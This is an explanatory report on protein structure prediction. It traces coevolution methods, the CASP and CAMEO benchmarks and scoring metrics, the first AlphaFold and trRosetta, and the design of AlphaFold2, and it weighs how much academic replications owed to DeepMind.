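# Academic replication of AlphaFold2 and how much the breakthrough depended on DeepMind

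## How protein structure prediction works and how it is tested

AlphaFold2 is a computer program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its building blocks. It was built by DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. In a 2020 blind test of such programs, its predictions came far closer to the true shapes than those of any academic group. In June 2021 a laboratory at the University of Washington released RoseTTAFold, which achieved much of that accuracy using what DeepMind had revealed in a conference talk. Other teams later retrained AlphaFold2's design from scratch. How far the breakthrough depended on DeepMind is largely a matter of what these replications prove, and judging them requires some knowledge of what the programs do and how researchers score them.

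### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. A cell links them in the order a gene specifies, and the chain then folds. The folded shape determines what the protein can do, such as speed up a chemical reaction, carry a signal through a cell's surface, or form muscle or horn. Biologists have measured these shapes since the late 1950s, mostly by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, and the work can be very slow. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) mention a receptor whose X-ray data they had failed to solve for almost a decade.

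The hope of computing the shape instead goes back to Christian Anfinsen, an American chemist who unfolded a protein and found that it always refolded into the same form. He concluded in 1961 that the amino acid sequence alone determines the structure. Predicting the structure is difficult because a chain has so many possible shapes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a chain of only 100 amino acids could take at least 10⁴⁷ shapes. Trying them at random would take longer than the age of the universe, yet a cell folds the chain in milliseconds.

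Protein structure prediction takes a protein's sequence and outputs the position of each atom in the final fold. How the chain folds into that shape is a separate problem. Simulating the physics works for a few small proteins, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), it takes too much computing power to be practical for larger ones. The method that scaled to larger proteins uses evolutionary information.

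### What an alignment reveals

Most proteins have relatives in other organisms, with different sequences but nearly the same shape. A multiple sequence alignment lines up the sequences of these relatives position by position. The invented example below has four organisms and eight positions. Each letter is an amino acid. K and R are positively charged, and E and D are negatively charged.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
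|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism A | G | K | L | S | P | E | A | R |
| Organism B | G | K | L | T | P | E | A | R |
| Organism C | G | E | L | S | P | K | A | D |
| Organism D | G | E | L | T | P | K | A | D |

Positions 2 and 6 change together, keeping opposite charges. This could be explained if the two touch in the folded protein. Opposite charges attract, so a mutation that flips one charge weakens the fold, and a second mutation that flips the other repairs it. Position 4 also varies, but with no relation to position 2.

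A standard statistic, mutual information, measures this. It compares how often each pair of letters occurs together, f(a,b), with how often it would by chance, f(a) f(b), and sums f(a,b) × log₂[f(a,b) / (f(a) f(b))] over all pairs. At positions 2 and 6, the pairs K–E and E–K each appear in half the rows, compared with the quarter expected by chance, so the sum is 1 bit. At positions 2 and 4, all four combinations each appear in a quarter of the rows, as expected by chance, so the sum is 0.

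Position 8 also scores 1 bit with both position 2 and position 6, but it may touch only one of them. If position 6 sits between the other two and touches both, positions 2 and 8 vary together without touching. Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, blamed this effect for much of the failure of earlier contact prediction. They fitted one statistical model to all pairs of positions at once, with a direct coupling for each pair. They chose the couplings that reproduce the observed pair frequencies while leaving the probabilities otherwise as even as possible. Four rows are far too few to fit such a model, but in a family of thousands of sequences, an indirect pair usually matches less often than the two contacts that link it, and the model can tell them apart.

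Marks and colleagues computed folds for fifteen proteins of 48 to 258 amino acids from alignments of roughly 2,000 to 72,000 sequences, using no known structure as a template. The typical error over at least two-thirds of each chain was 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Neighbouring carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. Lesk (2020) explains in *Not Enough Natural Data?* that contacts are enough to compute a fold because the distances between all pairs of points determine a shape, though they can't distinguish it from its mirror image, and chemical constraints make up for missing or imprecise distances.

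Charge swaps like the invented one do occur. In *The Structural Determinants of Intra-Protein Compensatory Substitutions*, Chaurasia and Dutheil (2022) traced one in MenD, a bacterial enzyme, where positions 109 and 174 exchanged charges on two separate branches of the family tree. They also found positions in another enzyme that coevolve without touching. Coevolving positions are in contact more often than chance would predict, but not always. From about 2017, neural networks became the main way to weigh such evidence, and they began to predict distances as well as contacts. These distance predictions form a distogram, a table of probabilities for the distance between every pair of amino acids.

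### The shared inputs and who paid for them

All of these methods need known structures to learn from and sequences to align, and both were public. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the archive of structures determined by experiment, opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to the review *Protein Data Bank*. It held over 180,000 by 2021. According to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* (Burley, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024), the US government has supported the archive continuously since its founding; the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy fund the American centre, which runs the archive with partners in Europe and Asia. Anyone may use the data free of charge.

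Running the archive costs less than the experiments that produced its structures. Burley, Bhikadiya and colleagues (2022), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*, estimate that repeating every experiment would cost about $20 billion, at $100,000 per structure. Research funders paid most of the original cost, and Lupas and colleagues describe many billions of dollars in public investment.

Protein sequences are far cheaper to obtain than structures, and biologists know over 200 million of them, roughly a thousand for every known structure. Swiss, European and American institutes jointly maintain the main collection, UniProt. Around 2012, most of its money came from the National Institutes of Health, with further support from the Swiss government, the European Commission and the National Science Foundation, according to the acknowledgments in *UniProtKB amid the turmoil of plant proteomics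 research*.

Metagenomics, the sequencing of DNA taken directly from soil, seawater or the gut, then added proteins from organisms that nobody has grown in a laboratory. *MGnify* reports that the collection of the same name, at the publicly funded European Bioinformatics Institute, grew from 50 million protein sequences to over 1.1 billion between its releases of August 2017 and May 2019. Another collection, BFD, groups 2.5 billion sequences into families. Alignments therefore became much deeper for everybody just before AlphaFold2 appeared. A private store of structures or sequences does not explain the gap between DeepMind and the universities.

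### CASP and CAMEO

In the early 1990s several groups reported that they could predict protein structures, but their methods tended to fail in real use. Some had tested them on proteins whose structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 to prevent this. Every two years the organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Research groups typically have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then score the predictions without knowing who made them. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, count 97 groups from 19 countries in the 2020 round, CASP14.

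The organisers sort the targets by difficulty. If the PDB already holds the structure of a related protein, a program can use it as a template. The hardest class, free modelling, covers targets with no detectable relative of known structure, so progress there is the best sign that a method can predict a fold without a template. There was little progress for most of CASP's history, and the best scores on these targets stayed below 40 out of 100 up to 2016.

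A CASP ranking does not reliably show how many groups had their own working methods. For one protein in CASP14, Lupas and colleagues found that 12 of the 20 top-ranked groups had submitted the output of tFold, a public server from the Chinese company Tencent, a few after small adjustments.

CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) runs the same kind of test every week. The PDB releases the sequences of forthcoming entries each Saturday and their structures the following Wednesday. In between, registered servers predict the structures of about 20 targets without human help. Robin, Haas and colleagues (2021) report in *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO)* that CAMEO scored 812 targets in 2020, compared with 84 in CASP14.

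CAMEO's weekly test matters particularly for replications because its targets are new to everyone. A group that finishes a program between CASP rounds can run it on old CASP targets, but those structures are already public, so the group has to keep them and their close relatives out of its training data, and readers have to trust that it did.

### Measuring accuracy

Most measures of accuracy first superimpose the predicted structure on the true one as closely as possible. They usually use only one atom per amino acid, the alpha carbon.

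The root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) is the square root of the average squared distance between each predicted atom and its true position. A lower RMSD is better. Squaring gives large errors great weight, so one loose end of the protein chain can give an otherwise good model a poor score.

GDT_TS, the main CASP score, is less strict. It is the average of the percentages of alpha carbons that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions.

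TM-score runs from 0 to 1. Each amino acid contributes 1/(1 + (d/d₀)²), where d is the error in its position and d₀ is a length that grows with the size of the protein. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the length of the chain. *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?* (Xu and Zhang, 2010) showed that two proteins scoring above 0.5 usually share a fold. Random pairs reach that value about once in 1.8 million comparisons.

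If a program places 90 of a protein's 100 amino acids within 0.5 Å of their true positions, but the other ten form a floppy tail that it places 20 Å away from its true position, the RMSD is √((90 × 0.5² + 10 × 20²)/100), or 6.3 Å, which looks like a failed prediction. However, the GDT_TS is 90 out of 100 and the TM-score is about 0.9 out of 1.

lDDT, the local distance difference test, needs no overlay. As SWISS-MODEL's *lDDT Local Distance Difference Test* sets out, it takes all pairs of atoms that lie within 15 Å of each other in the true structure, leaving out pairs inside the same amino acid, and finds what share of those distances the model preserves to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The average of the four shares is the score. A protein with two rigid halves on a hinge can score well even if the model has the hinge at the wrong angle, which would wreck an overlay. CAMEO favours lDDT for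 this reason, and because it covers all atoms.

Later comparisons in this report mostly use GDT_TS. Lupas and colleagues give rough meanings for its values, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues give the equivalent in ångströms for the highest values.

| GDT_TS | What the prediction looks like |
|---|---|
| 20 | Largely random |
| 50 | The overall fold is right, the details are not |
| 70 | The path of the chain is accurate, both overall and locally |
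| 90 | Close to an experimental structure, with an RMSD of about 1.5 Å |

### Four kinds of replication

People use "replication" for at least four different achievements, which have very different implications for what would have happened if DeepMind had not done the work.

Independent invention is the most telling evidence, because a second group reaching the same idea without knowing of the first shows that the idea was within the field's reach at that date. In a clear case from 2018, Jinbo Xu, an academic computer scientist, and DeepMind both moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), a blog post by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in that round, concludes that they probably did so separately. But this is evidence about only one idea, and building a system like AlphaFold2 requires making many ideas work together.

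Reconstruction means building a system of similar performance from a partial description, without code or a paper. It shows that the group had the skill, data and computers to fill in what the description left out. It cannot show when the group would have started on the right approach unprompted, because the group learned from the description which approach to try and that it works. The time a reconstruction takes is therefore a rough minimum for how long the group would have needed alone.

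In retraining, a team follows the full published method to produce new weights, the numbers a network learns in training and uses to make predictions. Success shows that the published method leaves out nothing essential, and it establishes how much computing the training takes. Outsiders can also remove parts of the system and measure how much accuracy falls. Retraining provides almost no evidence about whether anyone else would have invented the method, because the team learned it from the paper.

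Reusing released weights requires even less. A laboratory that downloads them can predict structures the same day, which shows that the tool is useful and takes few resources to run, but not that the laboratory could build such a tool itself.

### The question and the dates

DeepMind used public data to work on a problem that academics had defined, and it finished far ahead in a test that academics ran. A university group then closed much of the gap in about seven months, working from DeepMind's outline of its method. DeepMind may have contributed something that only it could have supplied at the time, or it may have been somewhat early with a result the field was about to reach. Which is true depends on how much of the academic work after December 2020 was the field's own and how much came from DeepMind's talk.

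- **December 2018:** DeepMind's first AlphaFold wins the free-modelling category at CASP13.
- **January 2020:** DeepMind publishes that system's method. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington and its collaborators publish trRosetta, an academic system built on similar ideas.
- **30 November to 4 December 2020:** AlphaFold2 dominates CASP14, and John Jumper, who led its development, outlines the design in a talk at the conference.
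- **May 2021:** Lupas and colleagues, who had helped to assess CASP14, publish an account of AlphaFold2 that still has to rely on the talk and on expert opinion.
- **June 2021:** Baker's laboratory releases RoseTTAFold as a preprint.
- **15 July 2021:** The AlphaFold2 paper appears, with code and weights. The RoseTTAFold paper appears the same day.
- **22 July 2021:** DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute open a free database of AlphaFold2 predictions. Its first release holds over 360,000 structures, by the count in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*.

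## trRosetta and the academic answer to the first AlphaFold

DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the free-modelling category of CASP13 by a wide margin, in the first round the company entered. About a year later Jianyi Yang of Nankai University, David Baker's laboratory and their collaborators released trRosetta, which scored higher on the same proteins. Academics had already published most of the ideas behind the first AlphaFold, so this episode is a good test of how close universities were to DeepMind before AlphaFold2.

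### What academic groups had by 2018

Around 2016 Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago began to treat contact prediction like image recognition. A contact map is a square grid with one cell for every pair of positions in the protein, marked 1 if the two lie within 8 Å of each other and 0 if they don't. Earlier machine-learning programs mostly predicted each cell separately. Xu's program, RaptorX-Contact, passed the whole grid of coevolution scores through a deep residual network. Each block of layers in such a network adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Each layer also combines information from nearby cells, so after dozens of layers the prediction for one pair depends on the pattern across much of the grid.

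The network also learns from thousands of protein families at once, whereas the coupling models that Marks and colleagues used have to be fitted to each family separately. The review *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* calls RaptorX-Contact a breakthrough, and by CASP13 most groups that predicted contacts had adopted similar networks. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) report in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* that one of these groups, at the University of Missouri, came third of 98 entrants.

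Xu (2018) then moved from contacts to distances in *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*. He sorted the distance between two atoms into 25 bins, most half an ångström wide, and trained the network to give each bin a probability. To fold the protein, he reduced each set of probabilities to a mean and a standard deviation. He then set the permitted range for each pair at one standard deviation either side of the mean and gave these ranges to CNS, a program that experimenters use to determine structures. CNS builds a structure that breaks as few of these limits as it can.

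On 37 hard targets from the 2016 round, this method found the right fold (a TM-score above 0.5) for 21, compared with 10 using the same group's contacts and 11 for the best entrant in the actual competition. Xu ran this test after the competition but trained only on structures that predated it. Folding all 37 proteins took about four hours on one 20-processor computer. The preprint appeared in November 2018, a few weeks before the CASP13 results, and according to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, some people in the field expected Xu to win.

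Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan had a much better folding engine. Its programs, I-TASSER and QUARK, assemble a trial structure from pieces of known structures, alter it a little at a time, and tend to keep the changes that lower an energy score. Each search takes many thousands of moves, and the programs have to run many searches. For CASP13 the group added contacts predicted by deep networks to the energy score. Zheng, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Deep-learning contact-map guided protein structure prediction in CASP13*, stress the need to balance those contacts against templates and general energy terms. *Improving fragment-based ab initio protein structure assembly using low-accuracy contact-map predictions* reports that, with these contacts, the QUARK server had a higher average GDT_TS on 64 hard CASP13 targets than any server from another group.

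Xu's conference slides, also titled *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*, compare the servers on 32 free-modelling targets, counting the best of each server's five attempts. Zhang's main server averaged a TM-score of 0.524, Xu's two distance-based servers about 0.50, and Baker's server, Robetta, 0.430. Xu's servers used more refined predictions than Zhang's but a much cruder folding step.

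### How the first AlphaFold folded a protein

DeepMind's network resembled Xu's but was much larger. In *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (2020), Senior, Evans and colleagues trained 220 residual blocks on about 29,000 protein domains, parts of proteins that fold more or less independently. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* puts the network at 21 million parameters. The network processed the grid of pairs in patches of 64 by 64 positions, and the program averaged overlapping patches to cover the whole protein. It produced a distogram with 64 bins between 2 and 22 Å for every pair.

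AlphaFold differed from Xu's program mainly in how it used the network's predictions. Suppose the network predicts that a pair is equally likely to be 6 Å or 14 Å apart, with no chance of any other distance. The mean is 10 Å and the standard deviation is 4 Å, so Xu's method would allow anything from 6 to 14 Å, including 10 Å, which the prediction excludes. AlphaFold converted the whole distribution into an energy-like score, or potential, with a minimum at each likely distance.

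The program took the negative logarithm of each probability, so that likely distances got low values, and drew a smooth curve (a spline) through the bins. It also subtracted the same quantity for a reference distribution, which came from a smaller network that knew the protein's length but not its sequence. Summed over all pairs of positions i and j, the distance potential is

V = −Σ [ln P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, alignment) − ln P(dᵢⱼ | length)].

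If the main network gives a pair a probability of 0.20 of being 6 Å apart and the reference gives 0.01, that distance scores −ln(0.20/0.01), or −3.0. If the two probabilities at 15 Å are 0.01 and 0.02, that distance scores +0.7. Moving the pair from 15 to 6 Å therefore lowers the total by 3.7. Without the reference, the sum would count general features of proteins thousands of times, once for every pair.

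The program then had to find the chain shape with the lowest total. A protein's backbone bends mainly by rotating around two bonds in each amino acid, so the two rotation angles, φ and ψ, are enough to describe its shape. AlphaFold computed every distance from these angles. It added a term favouring angles to which the network gave high probability, and another, borrowed from Baker's Rosetta software, that penalised overlapping atoms. Because the sum is smooth, the program could use calculus to work out how to change each angle to reduce it. It adjusted all the angles together, using a standard method called L-BFGS, and reached a minimum after a few hundred steps. That minimum might not be the lowest, so in CASP13 the team repeated the process 5,000 times per protein, with many runs starting from earlier good structures with random noise added to the angles.

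This simple procedure came late. DeepMind began CASP13 with fragment assembly, like Zhang's group, and switched to direct descent partway through the competition.

Senior and colleagues later removed parts of the potential to see which ones mattered. On 377 test proteins, the full system averaged a TM-score of about 0.64, and the average fell to 0.266 without the distance term. Removing the reference, the angle term or the overlap penalty made little difference. This does not support AlQuraishi's earlier claim in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the reference had a large effect. The team also merged the 64 bins into coarser ones, and accuracy dropped only when fewer than six were left, so Xu's 25 bins would have been enough for DeepMind's method.

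### The margin at CASP13

AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of 43 domains without easily usable templates, and the next best group did so on 14. CASP's assessors also rank groups by z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a prediction lies above the average for that target. AlphaFold's z-scores on the free-modelling targets added up to 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the runner-up, Zhang's group.

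AlQuraishi compared this lead with the field's own pace. He took the average rise in GDT_TS per round from CASP10 to CASP12 as one round's normal progress. Zhang's server gained almost exactly that much in 2018, while AlphaFold's advance was about 1.8 times as large. He warned that the average depends on very few rounds, whose targets varied in difficulty. He also pointed out that academics had made an advance of about the same absolute size between CASP11 and CASP12, which drew few headlines.

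DeepMind did not lead everywhere. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), a journal version of AlQuraishi's post, reports that Zhang's group won the template-based category. On one large target, T0950, Xu's server scored 0.56 and AlphaFold 0.43. Senior and colleagues wrote that their own predictions for hard targets were still not reliable enough for detailed study. In 2018, DeepMind was the strongest entrant in a quickly improving field, but it was still far from a solution.

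AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's gain came from simple ideas, such as minimising the whole distribution, and half from the engineering of the network. If he was right, a laboratory that heard the ideas explained could quickly get much of the gain.

### What trRosetta added

In *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations* (2020), Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues set out to combine the advances from CASP13. They posted the preprint on 18 November 2019, two months before DeepMind's full paper appeared. For AlphaFold's method, they cited DeepMind's short abstract for the CASP13 conference. By the definitions in the previous section, trRosetta is therefore partly a reconstruction, though it also contains new work.

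The new work was mostly in having the network predict angles as well as distances. A distance shows how far apart two amino acids are but not which way they face, which matters because, for instance, the two strands of a flat sheet have to face each other in a particular way to bond. Distances also can't distinguish a structure from its mirror image, which the review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* gives as a mathematical reason to predict angles too.

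Yang and colleagues added five angles for each pair of amino acids. One is the twist between the two amino acids around the line that joins their beta carbons, the first atoms of their side chains. The other four give the direction of each beta carbon as seen from the other amino acid. Together with the distance, these angles fully determine the relative position of the two stretches of backbone. NEMO, an academic program from 2018, had already predicted orientations, but it did not compete at CASP13.

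The network had 61 residual blocks, compared with AlphaFold's 220, and learned from 15,051 protein chains. Training used a new random subset of each alignment every time, so the network learned to handle alignments of many sizes. For a new protein, the program made several alignments and kept the one that gave the most confident predictions.

Rosetta then did the folding, in much the same way as AlphaFold:

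1. The program converted each probability into a score. For distances the score was −ln pᵢ + ln[(dᵢ/d_N)^1.57 × p_N], where pᵢ is the probability of bin i, dᵢ its distance, and p_N and d_N the values for the last bin, near 20 Å. A fixed formula thus took the place of AlphaFold's reference network.
2. It drew smooth curves through the scores and added some of Rosetta's general energy terms, such as those for hydrogen bonds and overlapping atoms.
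3. Starting from random backbone angles, it minimised the total. Some runs began with pairs that were close together along the chain and brought in distant pairs later. This produced 150 rough models, in which a single artificial atom stood for each side chain.
4. It added full side chains to the best 50, refined them under the same restraints, and chose the one with the lowest energy.

Yang and colleagues compared results on the 31 free-modelling domains of CASP13. The "basic" network in the table predicts only distances and lacks the improvements to alignment handling.

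| Method | Average TM-score | Blind prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's server | 0.491 | Yes |
| trRosetta, basic network | 0.537 | No |
| AlphaFold | 0.587 | Yes |
| trRosetta, full network, distances only | 0.592 | No |
| trRosetta, full network, distances and orientations | 0.625 | No |

trRosetta's lead over AlphaFold is 0.038, and the last column is a good reason not to make much of it. The structures were public by the time the team tested its program. Its training set contained only structures from before CASP13, but its alignments drew on newer and larger sequence collections, including metagenomic ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that this might exaggerate the gap. Orientations account for 0.033 of the score, and that comparison holds the alignments constant, so the benefit of the new idea is more secure than the victory over AlphaFold. The review *A comprehensive review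 and comparison of existing computational methods* also cites a test on CASP13 proteins in which AlphaFold's contacts were more accurate than trRosetta's.

A second test used 131 hard CAMEO targets from December 2018 to June 2019, all newer than the program's training structures and sequences. trRosetta's average score was 0.621, about 9% higher than that of Robetta, the best of the servers it was compared with. On the 66 hardest targets, its advantage was 22%. These predictions weren't blind either, and AlphaFold was not among the servers, but newer sequence data can't explain trRosetta's advantage.

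A university laboratory could afford the final training run of either trRosetta or the first AlphaFold. Each trRosetta network took about nine days on one Nvidia Titan RTX, a graphics card for desktop computers, and the program averaged five networks, for a total of about 45 GPU-days. DeepMind's main network took about five days on eight GPUs, and AlphaFold averaged four such networks, for a total of roughly 160 GPU-days if each took equally long. Neither figure includes the failed experiments that came first, which may be where DeepMind's resources helped most.

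Yang and colleagues matched experts' models even though they described their laboratory as relatively inexperienced in deep learning. They credited modern software packages, particularly TensorFlow, which Google had released for free, and said they had also benefited from the experts' experience.

The team released its code, trained network and alignments, and opened a web server, which Du, Su and colleagues (2021) describe in *The trRosetta server for fast and accurate protein structure prediction*. In January 2020, DeepMind released only AlphaFold's prediction networks, their weights and ready-made inputs for the CASP13 targets, for non-commercial research. A biologist with a new protein could use trRosetta immediately, but to use AlphaFold would first have had to write the missing parts.

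### Would Xu's and Zhang's methods together have matched AlphaFold?

AlQuraishi argued in 2018 that Xu's and Zhang's groups between them already knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold. The groups had worked separately and kept their methods to themselves until each round of CASP ended.

Academics already had the central idea of the first AlphaFold. In 2012 Xu and a colleague used a neural network to predict distances and turned the predictions into a potential for a particular protein. But they used the potential to rank candidate structures, and their predictions lacked the coevolution data that later made distances accurate. By 2018 Xu had accurate distances but gave CNS only a range for each pair. He ended his preprint by suggesting that the distances might work better inside a folding program such as Rosetta.

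Yang and colleagues tried almost exactly that. They obtained distance restraints for the CASP13 free-modelling targets from Xu's server and folded the proteins with Rosetta, which raised the average TM-score from 0.36 with CNS to 0.45. The new score is below even that of Zhang's server, so at face value it counts against AlQuraishi, but the starting figure is oddly low. Xu's slides give the same server an average of 0.498 on nearly the same targets. Xu's figure uses the best of five attempts, but in Xu's earlier tests that added only 0.01 to 0.03. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference. If Rosetta had added the same 0.09 to Xu's competition result, the total would have been about 0.59, level with AlphaFold. It might well have added less, because better models leave less room for improvement.

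The basic version of trRosetta gives a second estimate. Its contacts were about as accurate as those of the 2018 academic networks, it predicted only distances, and it used a strong folding program. It scored 0.537, almost halfway from Zhang's server to AlphaFold. Even this version had some advantage from coming later, because it used newer sequences and copied AlphaFold's approach of minimising the whole distribution.

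A combined academic system would probably have closed around half the gap in 2018, and AlQuraishi's stronger claim is possible but unproven. Nobody at CASP13 ran the exact combination he had in mind, which was Xu's distances in Zhang's engine. Zhang's group added predicted distances to its own pipeline for the next round, as Zheng, Li and colleagues describe in *Protein structure prediction using deep learning distance and hydrogen-bonding restraints in CASP14*. The rest of DeepMind's lead probably came from its better network. The full trRosetta network reached AlphaFold's level with distances alone, so academic groups could have matched that part too a year later, given better alignments.

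### A year to catch up, and CASP14

The trRosetta preprint appeared just under a year after DeepMind's talk at CASP13. That is fast for a small academic team, and it shows that an open explanation was enough for others to match the first AlphaFold without its code. It is weaker evidence of what academics would have done without the explanation. Xu's preprint suggests that somebody would soon have put accurate distances into a good folding program. But Yang and colleagues had learned from AlphaFold that simple minimisation worked, which even DeepMind had discovered only halfway through the competition.

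Baker's laboratory entered CASP14 in 2020 with systems based on trRosetta. Its main group finished second overall, far behind AlphaFold2, and its automatic server was one of the two best servers. The trRosetta systems still predicted distances and angles first and then folded the protein in a separate step, an approach DeepMind had replaced in AlphaFold2.

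## What DeepMind built in AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2 predicts a structure in a single network, with no separate folding step. The network converts an alignment into the positions of all non-hydrogen atoms. DeepMind could therefore use end-to-end training, which adjusts all parts of a network together to reduce the error in the final structure. Two academic programs from 2018, NEMO and AlQuraishi's RGN, had already been trained this way. AlQuraishi (2020) concedes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that neither could compete with the leading methods, because they worked from single sequences or limited evolutionary data.

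*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the full design. ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, is a good example for showing how the design works. It has 106 amino acids and few known relatives, and it was one of the free-modelling targets in CASP14.

### The alignment and the pair table

AlphaFold2 begins by searching public databases for sequences related to the target protein. Outeiral (2021), in *AlphaFold 2 is here*, found nothing new in this step, since most CASP14 entrants ran a similar search. One of the databases, BFD, was purpose-built, but it was public and several other teams used it. When Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins without BFD, the mean GDT score fell by 0.4 points. Removing MGnify instead lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1, so for most proteins one large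 metagenomic collection was enough.

For ORF8, the search found only 19 sequences. Accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little. The program also looks in the PDB for up to four related structures to use as templates (Hayduk, 2026, *The Annotated AlphaFold2*), but ORF8 had no detectable relative there.

The network keeps its working information in two tables. The alignment representation has a row for each sequence and a column for each position, so the one for ORF8 starts with 19 rows and 106 columns. The pair representation has a cell for every pair of positions, which gives 106 × 106 = 11,236 cells for ORF8. Each cell in both tables holds a list of numbers, which the network revises many times.

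Most earlier programs, including the first AlphaFold, reduced the alignment to coevolution scores before the network processed it. AlphaFold2's network works on the sequences themselves and has to extract the coevolution from them. Its pair table starts with only the target's own amino acids, their separation along the chain and any template.

### The Evoformer

The Evoformer, the largest part of the network, is a stack of 48 blocks that revise both tables. Most of its operations are forms of attention, the main mechanism of the transformer. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and language models such as GPT-3 use it. Attention updates each cell using a weighted average of the contents of the other cells in some group. During training, the network learns how to compute the weights from the cells' contents.

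A block first applies attention along each row of the alignment table, between the positions of one sequence. It adds a number from cell (i, j) of the pair table to the weight for positions i and j, so positions that already look close in space exchange more information. It then applies attention down each column, between organisms at a single position.

Next, the block updates the pair table from the alignment. For positions i and j, it takes each sequence in turn and multiplies every number in the cell for i by every number in the cell for j, then averages the products over all sequences. If the cells recorded only which amino acid each organism has, the result would be f(a,b), the pair frequencies used to calculate mutual information. But AlphaFold2 learns what to record, so it isn't limited to that statistic. rawMSA, an academic program from 2019, performed a similar step once, while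 AlphaFold2 repeats it in every block.

The repetition helps because each table makes the other easier to interpret. Outeiral gives an example with four positions, A, B, C and D. Suppose A and B vary together strongly enough for the network to place them close together. If they touch, the shape of the chain may imply that C and D are close too. A correlation between C and D that was too weak to mean much by itself then becomes useful evidence.

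Distances also have to fit together. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart. A network that predicts each distance separately can break this rule and describe a shape that can't exist. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair from the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. Leaving out some scaling steps, the update is

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ

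where zᵢⱼ is the content of the cell for i and j, and the network computes a and b from the cells for (i, k) and (j, k). The sum runs over every possible third position k, so for ORF8 one update covers 106³, or about 1.2 million, combinations. A second update uses the cells for (k, i) and (k, j), and a form of attention restricted to triangles does a similar job.

Jumper and colleagues developed triangle multiplication as a replacement for triangle attention that needed less computation. Networks with only one of the two produced highly accurate structures, but networks with both were more accurate, so the team kept both.

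These updates don't force the distances to obey the rule. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (AlQuraishi, 2021) says that many researchers, including AlQuraishi's own group, had tried to impose it mathematically. DeepMind only made it easy for the three sides of a triangle to exchange information, and let the network learn the rest.

### The structure module

The structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid triangle of three atoms, whose position and orientation are called its frame. All 106 of ORF8's triangles start at the same point and face the same way, and the module then moves them as if no chain joined them. This lets one region improve without disturbing the others, whereas in the first AlphaFold, changing one backbone angle moved everything beyond it. A penalty in the last stage of training encourages the triangles to link up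 properly. After the network has finished, a short physics calculation repairs the remaining faults, but it doesn't make the model more accurate by GDT or lDDT.

The module decides how to move the triangles by means of invariant point attention. Each amino acid generates several points in space, at positions relative to its own frame. The score that determines how much amino acid i takes from amino acid j is, without the scaling constants,

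qᵢ·kⱼ + bᵢⱼ − γ Σₚ ‖Tᵢ∘qᵢₚ − Tⱼ∘kⱼₚ‖²

The first term compares two lists of learned numbers, as in ordinary attention, and bᵢⱼ comes from the pair table. In the last term, qᵢₚ and kⱼₚ are the points, Tᵢ and Tⱼ convert them from each amino acid's frame into shared coordinates, and γ is a learned weight. The score falls as the points get further apart, so an amino acid takes most of its information from its neighbours in space. The attention is called "invariant" because rotating or shifting the whole protein moves all the points together and leaves these distances unchanged. AlQuraishi thinks the Structured Transformer, an earlier network by John Ingraham and colleagues, inspired the design.

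The module repeats this eight times with the same weights, rotating and shifting every triangle at the end of each round. It then predicts the side-chain angles and gives each amino acid a confidence score, pLDDT, which estimates its lDDT.

### Recycling

AlphaFold2 refines its first structure by feeding it back into the Evoformer, along with the revised tables, and running the whole network three more times. DeepMind calls this recycling. In training, the number of passes varies at random and the network learns only from the last one, which saves a great deal of computing.

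To see how a predicted structure develops inside the network, Jumper and colleagues froze the network and trained a separate structure module for each of its 48 blocks. Four passes through the network produced 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a bacterial transporter with thousands of related sequences in its alignment, the right fold appeared within the first few blocks. ORF8's fold changed several times and was right only near the end of the 192 structures.

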